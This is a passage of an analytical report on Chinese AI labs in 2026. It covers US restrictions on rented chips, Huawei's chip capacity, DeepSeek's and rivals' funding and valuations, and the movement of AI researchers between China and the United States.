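Companies may also challenge the rule. BIS says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate this. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided.

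### Moonshot's release schedule

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the chips it trains its models on and prefers overseas providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot would expect 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it lost all its overseas compute. The same person thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

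Reuters' sources also said that Moonshot was trying to rent more compute in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Renting in Europe would not solve the legal problem, because the rule covers data centres everywhere.

Longer intervals between flagship releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose Moonshot's flagship is five months behind the best American model when it comes out. Just before the next flagship arrives, it would be 11 months behind if Moonshot releases one every six months, and 17 months behind if it releases one every 12 months. Updates between flagships, such as K3.1 Pro, would reduce both figures.

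Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that Alibaba relies more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. DeepSeek is less exposed because it builds its own clusters, though it still needs to buy chips for them.

### How far Huawei can fill the hole

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's figures, including a comparison of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip with Nvidia's B300. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

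| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one chip | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory speed of one chip | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Assumed price of one chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

At these prices, Nvidia's chip makes 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's, but the two provide the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chip therefore compares better on tasks limited by memory speed, such as generating text for customers.

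Liang is more optimistic. He told investors that Huawei's 950 SuperPod, which links thousands of chips, was comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. But he was counting four Huawei chips for every Nvidia chip, and he considered even twice the price comparable. He estimated that Huawei was two years behind by comparing when whole systems went on sale. Epoch AI compares single chips and finds Huawei's Ascend 950 about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which suggests a lag of four years. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

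Liang and Epoch AI agree that Huawei cannot make enough chips. Epoch AI says the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

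Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that Liang considered the 16,000 chips equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. They would equal only about 2,400 B300s by Epoch AI's comparison of peak speeds.

Liang estimated that training a model with 800 billion active parameters would take 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting the research beforehand. That is more than 12 times DeepSeek's allocation, but only about a fifth of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could therefore give one lab enough chips for this by diverting them from other customers. This supports Liang's complaint that too many Chinese companies train base models, although Beijing would not necessarily choose DeepSeek to receive the chips.

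Chinese labs have already trained models on Chinese chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on them, and Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues' account, reports that Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's V4 was also partly trained on Huawei chips, though Huawei did not specify which stage. In August, Triolo expected Moonshot and Alibaba to move to Huawei gradually, starting with serving customers and post-training, and to keep pretraining on Nvidia chips for as long as they could get them. The new rule may force them to move sooner. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

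### Other explanations

Liang contradicted his own claim at the same meeting. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he thought American labs were furthest ahead in labelling data, but said that time was the bottleneck there and that Chinese labs could not catch up faster even with more money or chips. He expected them to handle the problem fairly well within a year. Minutes earlier he had said that DeepSeek could not pay for as much labelling as American labs, so money may matter too, but neither answer makes chips the main obstacle.

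Liang also says that early exploration needs hardly any chips. If so, a shortage of chips cannot explain why so few people in China work on memory or continual learning, which supports Yao's argument about risk. But researchers may hesitate to start work that their lab lacks the chips to test. Some of the caution that Yao attributes to culture may therefore be a sensible response to the shortage.

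In 2026, access to chips limited DeepSeek more than money did. Liang said that training a model of the largest American size was beyond the company, even with its new funding of about $7.4 billion. He estimated that it would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost $2 billion, so the price of the chips alone does not explain why he thought such a model was out of reach. He probably included the experiments needed beforehand and the cost of running the model, and Chinese buyers may also pay more for chips. He told the investors he was worried about finding enough chips and would be delighted to spend all the money within six months.

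Training on American models' answers, known as distillation, can hide a Chinese lab's shortage of compute, because other companies' chips have done some of the computation. When American labs block distillation, the Chinese lab may look as if it has suddenly run short of chips, even if its supply has not changed. This makes Zhipu's delay with GLM-5.5 hard to interpret.

Comparisons within China also weaken Liang's claim. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have far more money than the start-ups, and he said the big internet companies had received many more Huawei chips than DeepSeek. Yet their chips have not given them a clear lead, and the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index in the autumn came from Moonshot, a start-up. The big companies may have less compute for research than their size suggests, since they have so many customers to serve.

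### Whether scarcity made the labs efficient

At the January summit, Lin asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. He said rich labs sometimes waste chips on models that turn out to be useless. Poor labs, he said, have to design their algorithms and computing systems to suit each other, which rich labs have little incentive to do. Liang similarly told investors that American labs had not learned to cut costs because they did not have to.

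DeepSeek's memory-saving attention fits this account, and so does the programming language it developed to depend less on Nvidia's software. According to the minutes, using that language on Huawei's chips reduces performance by only 1 to 2 percent. But rich companies also look for ways to save compute, as Google did with grouped-query attention.

All Chinese labs faced the same export controls, but they did not all respond as DeepSeek did. Liang told investors that other start-ups did not make low cost a goal because cheaper answers would bring in less money. In 2024, nearly two years after the controls began, he still thought Chinese labs were less efficient than American ones. Scarcity probably helped labs that already wanted to save compute, but it was not enough by itself to make a lab efficient.

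It also has drawbacks. Graylin says Chinese engineers spend time adapting models to domestic chips, which adds to the shortage of compute. Lin described a missed chance to design models and chips together. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still use the Transformer design three years later, since a new chip took that long to develop. He answered that he did not even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models still used the Transformer three years later, and he deeply regrets not pushing the chip team harder.

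Efficiency is also a weak advantage for a lab that publishes its methods. If DeepSeek finds a way to train a model with half the compute, an American lab with 20 times as many chips can use the same method and keep its 20-fold lead in computing power.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The new controls will provide a partial test because some labs rely more on overseas chips than others. The table lists what each explanation predicts for 2027.

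| If the main cause is | Expect in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Compute | Moonshot and Alibaba slow down more than DeepSeek, and DeepSeek gains on American labs as its new chips arrive |
| Access to American models' answers | Labs that distilled heavily lose ground even if they have enough chips, while ByteDance does not |
| Labelled data | The gap narrows by the middle of the year, even for labs that gain few chips |
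| Caution | Labs with many more chips go on improving known methods and open no new directions |

Moonshot's results alone will not settle whether computing power explains the gap, because it may lose overseas chips and answers from American models at the same time. DeepSeek is a better test of Liang's claim. He said the company aimed to cut its lag from 12–18 months to 3–6 months. If it buys most of the chips he wants and the lag hardly changes, compute was not the main obstacle.

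Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark would be the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. He expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks switching to Chinese chips could make Chinese labs less vulnerable to American restrictions over time.

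## How the choice of strategy affects investment

Few Chinese AI start-ups earn enough to pay for their own chips, so most have to persuade investors that their strategy will work. In 2026 DeepSeek, whose founder tells investors that profit can wait, raised more in one private round than any Chinese AI company before it. The round appears to reward original research, but investors also paid high prices for Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, which rely more on following other labs or on low prices. The two that trade in Hong Kong have since lost most of their peak value.

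### DeepSeek's first round

In April 2026, DeepSeek's first outside investment was reportedly going to be at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder. The round closed in June and raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who valued the company at about 400 billion yuan at that point, while JRJ's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026) gives a figure of more than 350 billion.

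Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself. According to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The games company NetEase and the online retailer JD.com also invested.

Most of these backers invested in DeepSeek through a limited partnership in which Liang makes the decisions. They have no votes and must hold their stakes for five years. The exception is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights. At a valuation of $50 billion, its investment bought about 0.3 percent of the company.

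Liang did not need such terms to stay in charge in June. He owned nearly 90 percent of DeepSeek before the investment, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, and outside investors bought less than a tenth of it for about 30 billion yuan. The terms probably matter more for later rounds, when he has to sell more of the company, and for keeping investors from pressing for a quick sale.

The reasons investors accepted them can only be inferred. They may have believed in the research plan Liang presented to them in May, but Mint also reports that some pushed the company to find more ways to charge users, which suggests that they had not fully accepted the plan.

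### The leak and the second round

In July DeepSeek was seeking a second funding round at a pre-money valuation of about 480 billion yuan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that the founder, Liang, verbally told prospective backers to hold off after his private remarks spread online. The remarks concerned DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States, which few founders would want to publicize while raising money.

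Investors do not seem to have minded. DeepSeek returned to the talks and raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The final sum was about 105.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value afterwards at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), while etnet's *DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion.

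| | First round, closed June 2026 | Second round, registered November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum raised | more than 50 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value including the new money | 350–400 billion yuan | 608–616 billion yuan |
| Largest outside backers | Tencent, about 10 billion; CATL, about 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, about 10 billion each |

Yicai Global put DeepSeek's value at 510 billion yuan before the new investment, 6 percent more than the company had asked for in July. The release of V4.1 Flash in September may have raised the valuation, so it is impossible to tell what price Liang would have got without the leak.

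World Journal reports that demand exceeded supply and that DeepSeek vetted applicants, gave them limited information and left them almost no room to negotiate. It says that financial firms cared about valuation and returns, while most industrial companies hoped to work with DeepSeek on products. The new shareholders include the memory chipmaker ChangXin, the phone maker Vivo and two telecoms operators. Companies like these may value a stake for the connection to DeepSeek, whatever they think of Liang's research.

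### What shareholders ask of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, much earlier in their growth than most technology companies go public. A commentary on the investment site Stockopedia attributes the early listings partly to US-China tension, which had reduced venture capital, and warns that shareholders would bear risks that are hard to calculate. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion (about $550 million), over two thirds of it from eleven large investors who had committed beforehand, according to Conventus Law. MiniMax raised HK$4.82 billion, as The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports.

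Zhipu reported in its prospectus that it lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million, and that it planned to spend about 70 percent of the offering proceeds on research, according to a summary by the broker uSMART. MiniMax reported losses of $465 million for 2024 and $512 million for the first nine months of 2025. It said in a draft prospectus published by the Hong Kong exchange, HKEX, that it expected its losses to keep growing.

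Six months after listing, MiniMax and Zhipu looked much alike. The table takes MiniMax's results from MiniMax (2026) and Zhipu's from Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, and converts yuan at Ekonomim's rate. The adjusted loss excludes items such as share-based pay.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
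| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Research spending per dollar of revenue | $2.23 | $2.55 |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |

Zhipu's revenue was about 30 percent below analysts' average forecast, according to Lianhe Zaobao, and MiniMax's was about 19 percent below the forecast given in wallstreet-online's *MiniMax vervierfacht Umsatz* (2026). So public shareholders had paid for growth even faster than a fourfold or fivefold increase in a year.

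The movements of the two share prices are better evidence of what they want than any statement of strategy.

| 2026 | What happened | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| June | Zhipu releases GLM-5.2 | Zhipu's market value briefly passes HK$1 trillion |
| June | MiniMax halves the price of its M3 model | MiniMax falls sharply |
| September | DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash | Both fall |
| 19–22 October | MiniMax releases a model that disappoints investors | MiniMax falls below its issue price of HK$165 |
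| Late November | Washington restricts rented chips | Both lose about a third within a week |
| 3–4 December | Early test results for MiniMax's M4 | MiniMax rises 37 percent in two days |

Shareholders reacted to how a model compared with its rivals and to what its maker could charge for it. They did not visibly reward a new method in any of these cases, and they disliked a price cut, the usual way to win market share. MiniMax's Yan Junjie argues that the long-term contest is about delivering intelligence to more people at lower cost, and use of its models grew twentyfold between January and July. Yet the shares had peaked by March, and ifeng's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) attributes their fall to competition, high costs and slow progress in making money. *MÄRKTE ASIEN/OpenAI-Umsatzentwicklung schickt Börsen auf Talfahrt* (Gosenheimer, 2026) mentions reports that M4 had the highest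 score among freely available models on 27 of 30 tests, and the December rise followed these reports.

Share prices also moved for other reasons. In late November, the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive was dragging down AI shares everywhere. 黃 reports in *智譜從暴漲近20倍到暴跌85%* that Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X, said the new American rule closed a roundabout route to Nvidia's computing power and could make model development slower and more expensive. This would affect both leading labs and followers.

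The share price also decides how cheaply a listed lab can raise more money. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) reports that in July Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 or more, to raise about $4 billion for research. Zhipu could ask that price because one of its models had impressed the market in June. On 1 December the shares closed at HK$379.20, so Zhipu would have had to sell about 83 million of them to raise the same amount, and a buyer who paid HK$1,588 had lost 76 percent.

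### Moonshot's private rounds

Moonshot has so far raised its money privately, including more than $2 billion in May from Meituan, the state telecoms operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026). In July, days after releasing Kimi K3, it was closing a round at a $31.5 billion valuation and arranging another at up to $50 billion (Dina, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, 2026). It has since closed the second round at about $50 billion. The timing suggests that K3 raised the valuation, but Moonshot had also started planning its listing, and investors often pay more when they expect to be able to sell soon.

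It plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and to raise as much as $5 billion. The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) warns that market conditions may make this difficult. Thea Jamison, a fund manager in New York, told the newspaper that investors were now focusing more on returns.

### The technology groups

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can decide how much to spend on models without first selling new shares. Alibaba's net income in the three months to September was 64.4 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *Global Tech Selloff Snares Chinese Stocks Amid Doubts About the AI Boom*. That is more than DeepSeek raised in its first round, and about 30 times what Zhipu spent on research in half a year. Alibaba's shares rose on the day Zhipu's fell by 7 percent and MiniMax's by 11 percent. Its shareholders were responding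 to the results of the whole group, and most of the group's business has little to do with Qwen.

Tencent has hedged by training its own models while also putting roughly 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds, in addition to its earlier investment in Moonshot.

Even DeepSeek has raised modest sums by American standards. Its two rounds came to about $23 billion. Anthropic's November listing alone raised $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. American labs also earn far more from customers. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales were running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July. That is about $178 million a day, more than Zhipu's revenue for the first half of the year.

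### What the state buys

According to Mint, the national AI fund once planned to lead DeepSeek's first funding round but ended up with a very small stake. In the second round, World Journal reports, state-owned investors supplied over 21 billion yuan, more than a fifth of the money. They included China Mobile and China Telecom, and JRJ also lists funds belonging to the city of Hefei. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the backers.

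But most of that money came without votes, so the state has very little formal say as a shareholder in what DeepSeek does, despite investing a good deal. World Journal reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not join Liang's partnership, which means other state investors accepted terms a government might be expected to refuse.

The Chinese state has more influence over AI labs as a regulator than as an investor. Moonshot is dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company and moving its investors into a Chinese company, because Beijing wants companies to give up such offshore structures before they list, as wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* reports. StepFun has already done so. In November the securities regulator informally told banks to pause new listings, according to a Financial Times report that The Straits Times cites. Officials who can delay a listing have influence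 over a lab that needs the money, even if the state owns no stake in it. None of these reports describes officials using these powers to tell a lab what research to do.

### Whether investors pay for a strategy

Dividing a company's value by its yearly revenue gives a rough idea of how much investors are paying for its future. The revenue figures for three of the companies in the table are annualised, which means recent sales are projected over a whole year. DeepSeek's figure is the few hundred million dollars that Liang forecast in May for 2026, taken here as $300–500 million.

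| Company | Value | Yearly revenue | Value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $92 billion, November | $300–500 million | about 180–300 |
| Moonshot | $50 billion, latest private round | $1 billion, August | 50 |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion, 24 November | $65 billion, July | 23 |
| Zhipu | $24 billion, 1 December | $1.6 billion, August | 15 |

DeepSeek's multiple is by far the highest, which fits the idea that investors will pay for research before it earns anything. Its revenue may have grown well beyond the May forecast, but it would have to exceed $1.8 billion a year to bring the multiple down to Moonshot's. Private and public prices are also hard to compare, since a few buyers negotiated DeepSeek's while Zhipu's changes every day.

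In June, Zhipu was worth $95 billion on the stock market and DeepSeek was valued at $59 billion. By early December, DeepSeek's value had risen by more than half and Zhipu's had fallen by three quarters, though neither had changed its strategy in a way that could explain this. DeepSeek's valuation had also risen at least fivefold between April and June. Liang's message can't explain that rise, because he had been saying much the same thing since 2023. During those months, DeepSeek released V4 and Chinese AI shares soared.

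Investors also backed several strategies at once. Of the seven Moonshot backers that China Money Network names, five (Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile, IDG Capital and CPE) also invested in DeepSeek. These investors have not chosen between original research and a cheaper path, and seem mainly to want a share in whichever Chinese lab wins. Fear of missing out, which Zhu Xiaohu earlier suspected was why funds back model makers, explains these investments at least as well as an interest in research does.

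### How the money changes the labs

Zhipu's business has changed most. It used to earn most of its income from installations for clients, but in the first half of 2026, 86.5 percent of its revenue came from selling access to models over the internet, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Income from installations fell by a fifth. Selling access is growing much faster but earns less on each sale, and Zhipu's gross margin fell from 50 percent to 26.4 percent. It also exposes Zhipu to price competition from DeepSeek and uses chips that the company needs for training. Demand for Zhipu's coding models probably caused much of this shift, though a listed company with growth forecasts to meet had good reason to welcome it.

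The new money has not made Zhipu less ambitious. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, reports that the company put AGI ahead of quick profits in July, during a slump in chip companies' shares. It wants to raise a further 15 billion yuan in Shanghai and spend 12 billion of it on its base model, according to The Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*. *Z.AI Aktie* (2026) reports that a sale of shares and convertible bonds in September raised about $5 billion, mainly for computing power and the next model.

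The need for revenue is also changing how labs handle openness. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to have them host Kimi and share the income. Zhipu is considering similar deals. These arrangements would let a lab keep its models open and still earn something from the most popular ones.

DeepSeek's backers have the least power to change their lab, yet it has moved some way towards what they asked for. It has enlarged its teams for AI agents, which it can charge for, and spends more on data centres, though Liang wanted both for its research anyway.

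DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, the exchange's section for technology companies, and is aiming for early 2027. A listing would put more pressure on Liang's terms, because public shareholders could sell when they like, unlike the investors in his partnership. With about two thirds of the company, Liang could still decide what DeepSeek works on, but a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips, as it now does for Zhipu.

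## How the choice of strategy affects where researchers go

The kind of researcher a Chinese lab needs depends on its strategy. A lab that wants to reproduce a known method can save months by hiring someone who has already used it at an American company. Nobody yet knows how to solve problems such as continual learning, so a lab working on them may do as well with a bright graduate as with a veteran. A change of strategy can also lead researchers to leave. When 01.AI gave up training very large models, most of the staff who had trained them went to Alibaba.

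### Returnees and new graduates

Liang Wenfeng said in his 2024 interview, translated by ChinaTalk, that nobody on the DeepSeek-V2 team had come back from overseas. Most were new graduates of top universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students, or people a few years out of university. He accepted that the world's 50 best experts might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

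His claim covered one team, and DeepSeek does hire people with experience abroad. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that Pan Zizheng, who had a doctorate in computer science, joined DeepSeek in 2023 instead of staying at Nvidia.

The technology groups have recruited more senior people. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had led several AI agent projects at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google who had helped develop the Gemini models, to run research in its AI arm. In January 2026 Alibaba recruited Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini. Liu describes a typical career as a first degree in China, a doctorate in America or Europe, some years at a large technology company and then a senior job at home.

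Liang's reasoning supports this kind of hiring. He argues that copying a method doesn't give a lab the know-how of the people who found it. If so, the quickest legitimate way to get that know-how is to hire one of them. But returnees know what worked at OpenAI or Google only up to the day they left, so the benefit fades unless the new team can keep making its own discoveries.

It is too early to measure what these hires have achieved. Tencent says that work on its Hunyuan model has become much more active since Yao arrived, but the claim is vague and Tencent has an interest in making it. To Vima notes that ByteDance built its powerful video generator within a year of bringing back a Google researcher, but ByteDance also had a lot of money and a large research staff.

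### Pay and purpose

ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff early in 2026 that Doubao still lagged behind the world's best and that the company needed to attract more top people. He promised leading pay in every major market. According to TMTPost's *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*, the company had already enlarged its bonus pool, which includes stock options, by 35 percent for the 2025 reviews and raised the top and bottom of the pay range at every job level.

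Other Chinese companies have begun to match American salaries. When Meta said in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff, Beijing headhunter Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to the company's home town in California. Some of his clients had authorised him to match or exceed Silicon Valley pay, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. One postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that technology companies were offering 2 million to 3 million yuan (roughly $300,000 to $450,000) a year for technical management jobs. Those offers are far below the $100 million packages that Meta offered a few star researchers in 2025.

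Shares are a less certain reward, since Zhipu's had fallen about three quarters below their July offering price by December. DeepSeek's shares had no outside price until the company first took outside money in 2026. Now that investors have set a price, recruits can compare an offer of DeepSeek shares with one from ByteDance.

Liang Wenfeng has relied instead on the appeal of hard problems. When Waves asked how a company that avoided publicity could recruit, he answered that the most talented people want to work on the hardest problems. He thought China underestimated such people because its companies did so little difficult research. DeepSeek looked for passion and curiosity, and he said many of its staff cared more about research than money.

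Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's staff generally do not work overtime, have no performance targets and follow an unwritten vision, according to *Despite China's 996 culture* (Royle, 2026). "996" means working from nine to nine, six days a week, which is common in Chinese technology companies although China outlawed it in 2021. Liang said DeepSeek avoids this schedule because research needs a relaxed environment and the company does very few things. He wanted employees to have half their working time free for their own projects.

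A lab's stated purpose helps it recruit if it sorts applicants by what they want. Someone who mainly wants a high salary can go to ByteDance, while someone who wants to choose their own research problems may accept less money at DeepSeek. Any company can say it is building AGI, so applicants need a reason to believe it. DeepSeek has given them one by turning down work that would have earned money, such as video generation.

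Liang was talking to investors at the meeting, not to staff as Royle says, and the investors had reason to worry about people leaving. About half of the core researchers were labelling data at the time, so they could have had free time only if the labelling fitted into the assigned half of their week.

Long hours do not necessarily deter ambitious researchers. A former student who worked briefly with Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told the Wall Street Journal that Tang's university team was "notoriously intense" and that people sometimes stayed in the lab until 3 a.m. By the 2010s, Tang's former students had begun taking jobs at leading Silicon Valley companies.

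### Where DeepSeek's authors came from

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined how much of DeepSeek's staff was home-grown. They searched OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that records authors' institutions, for the 223 people credited on the company's first five main papers, and found institutions for 201. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had only ever listed Chinese institutions, and 49 had listed an American one. Most of those 49 had spent just a year in the United States.

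An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation, and most of them are now in China.

According to the update, 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers return from America, because everyone in the sample had worked on a DeepSeek paper. Someone who earned a doctorate at Stanford and stayed to work for Google would not be in the sample.

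OpenAlex also mixes up people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Liang Wenfeng among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas Waves stressed his purely local background and his studies at Zhejiang University. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and FuelCell Energy. Augustyn (2026) reported in *Significant errors in author information* that OpenAlex appeared to have merged the AI researcher Miaosen Pang with a biomedical researcher.

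Mistakenly merging two people's records adds institutions to one person's history, so these errors probably make DeepSeek look more international than it is. Merging also adds citations, which may partly explain why the researchers with American links appear the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations each. However, a foreign master's degree that led to no published paper would be missing from the records, which would make DeepSeek look less international than it is.

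Citation counts cast some doubt on Liang's description of his staff as beginners. In early 2025 the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, fairly close to the 338 for the OpenAI team behind o1. The comparison is imperfect because not all DeepSeek authors are researchers, and 47 of the 197 on the V3 paper worked only in data annotation, business or compliance.

DeepSeek seems to have kept its most regular authors for more than a year. In February 2025, 31 people had signed all five papers. By April 2026 there were seven papers, and 31 people had signed all of them. These should be the same 31 people, since anyone who signed all seven must have signed the first five. However, a paper can credit someone who has since left.

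Publishing makes it easier for rivals to find these people, since every paper lists its authors. The median author's citations rose to 681 in the update. DeepSeek's openness helps it recruit, but it also helps other companies hire its researchers away, which may be why Liang told investors that losing people was the company's biggest risk.

### How many stay in America

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten, including Yang Zhilin, had moved to China, and three had gone elsewhere.

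Even if these 100 people were typical, the sample is so small that the true share returning to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. The study also leaves out everyone who arrived in the United States after 2019, and it ended before the senior hires of 2026. Later figures show more people returning to China and many more never leaving it.

| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
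|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had returned | 12% in 2019 | 28% in 2025 | Liu, from The Economist |
| Researchers with Chinese first degrees who were in China | less than half the later share, in 2019 | nearly 70% in 2025 | City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* |
| Top AI researchers working in China | 27.1% in 2022 | 40.6% in 2025 | The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* |
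| Top AI researchers working in the United States | 46.4% in 2022 | 34.2% in 2025 | The Information |
| Researchers whom three recruitment firms helped move from the United States to China | fewer than ten in a year | more than 30 in the year to April 2026 | VietNamNet, from the Financial Times |

The first row is consistent with the finding that 87 of 100 stayed. The Economist looked at a new set of conference authors each time, so its 2025 figure includes younger people who recently trained abroad, in America and elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group that was already in the United States in 2019. Both results fit a pattern in which earlier arrivals stay and newer ones are more willing to leave.

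The figures for 2022 depend on the method. An earlier count by the Paulson Institute, an American research institute, put the American share that year at 42 percent rather than 46.4. Measured from 42 percent, the fall to 34.2 percent would be about eight points instead of twelve.

The recruitment firms' figure is the most recent but the least reliable, because it covers only their own clients and the firms benefit from the impression that many researchers are returning to China. Thirty people is also few compared with the number of Chinese researchers in America. But as Liu points out, many of the returnees hold senior posts, and one person such as Wu Yonghui can influence a whole company's research. Some researchers also move the other way, such as the AI engineers Meta recently hired from Alibaba.

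The larger change for Chinese labs in general is in the supply of graduates. An official at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that about 20 percent of its engineering graduates now apply for doctorates in the United States, down from 50 percent before the pandemic. DeepSeek can hire more of its staff in China partly because fewer graduates leave.

### What governments do

The US government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States and to stay. Visa restrictions and delays since 2018 left many students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. More recently, the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy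 Institute, argues that the United States has gained a great deal from educating Chinese students and stands to lose by keeping them out.

China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, but it attracts few foreigners. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Chinese labs that recruit abroad therefore mostly recruit Chinese people.

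Beijing has also begun to control where those people travel. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than their rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives.

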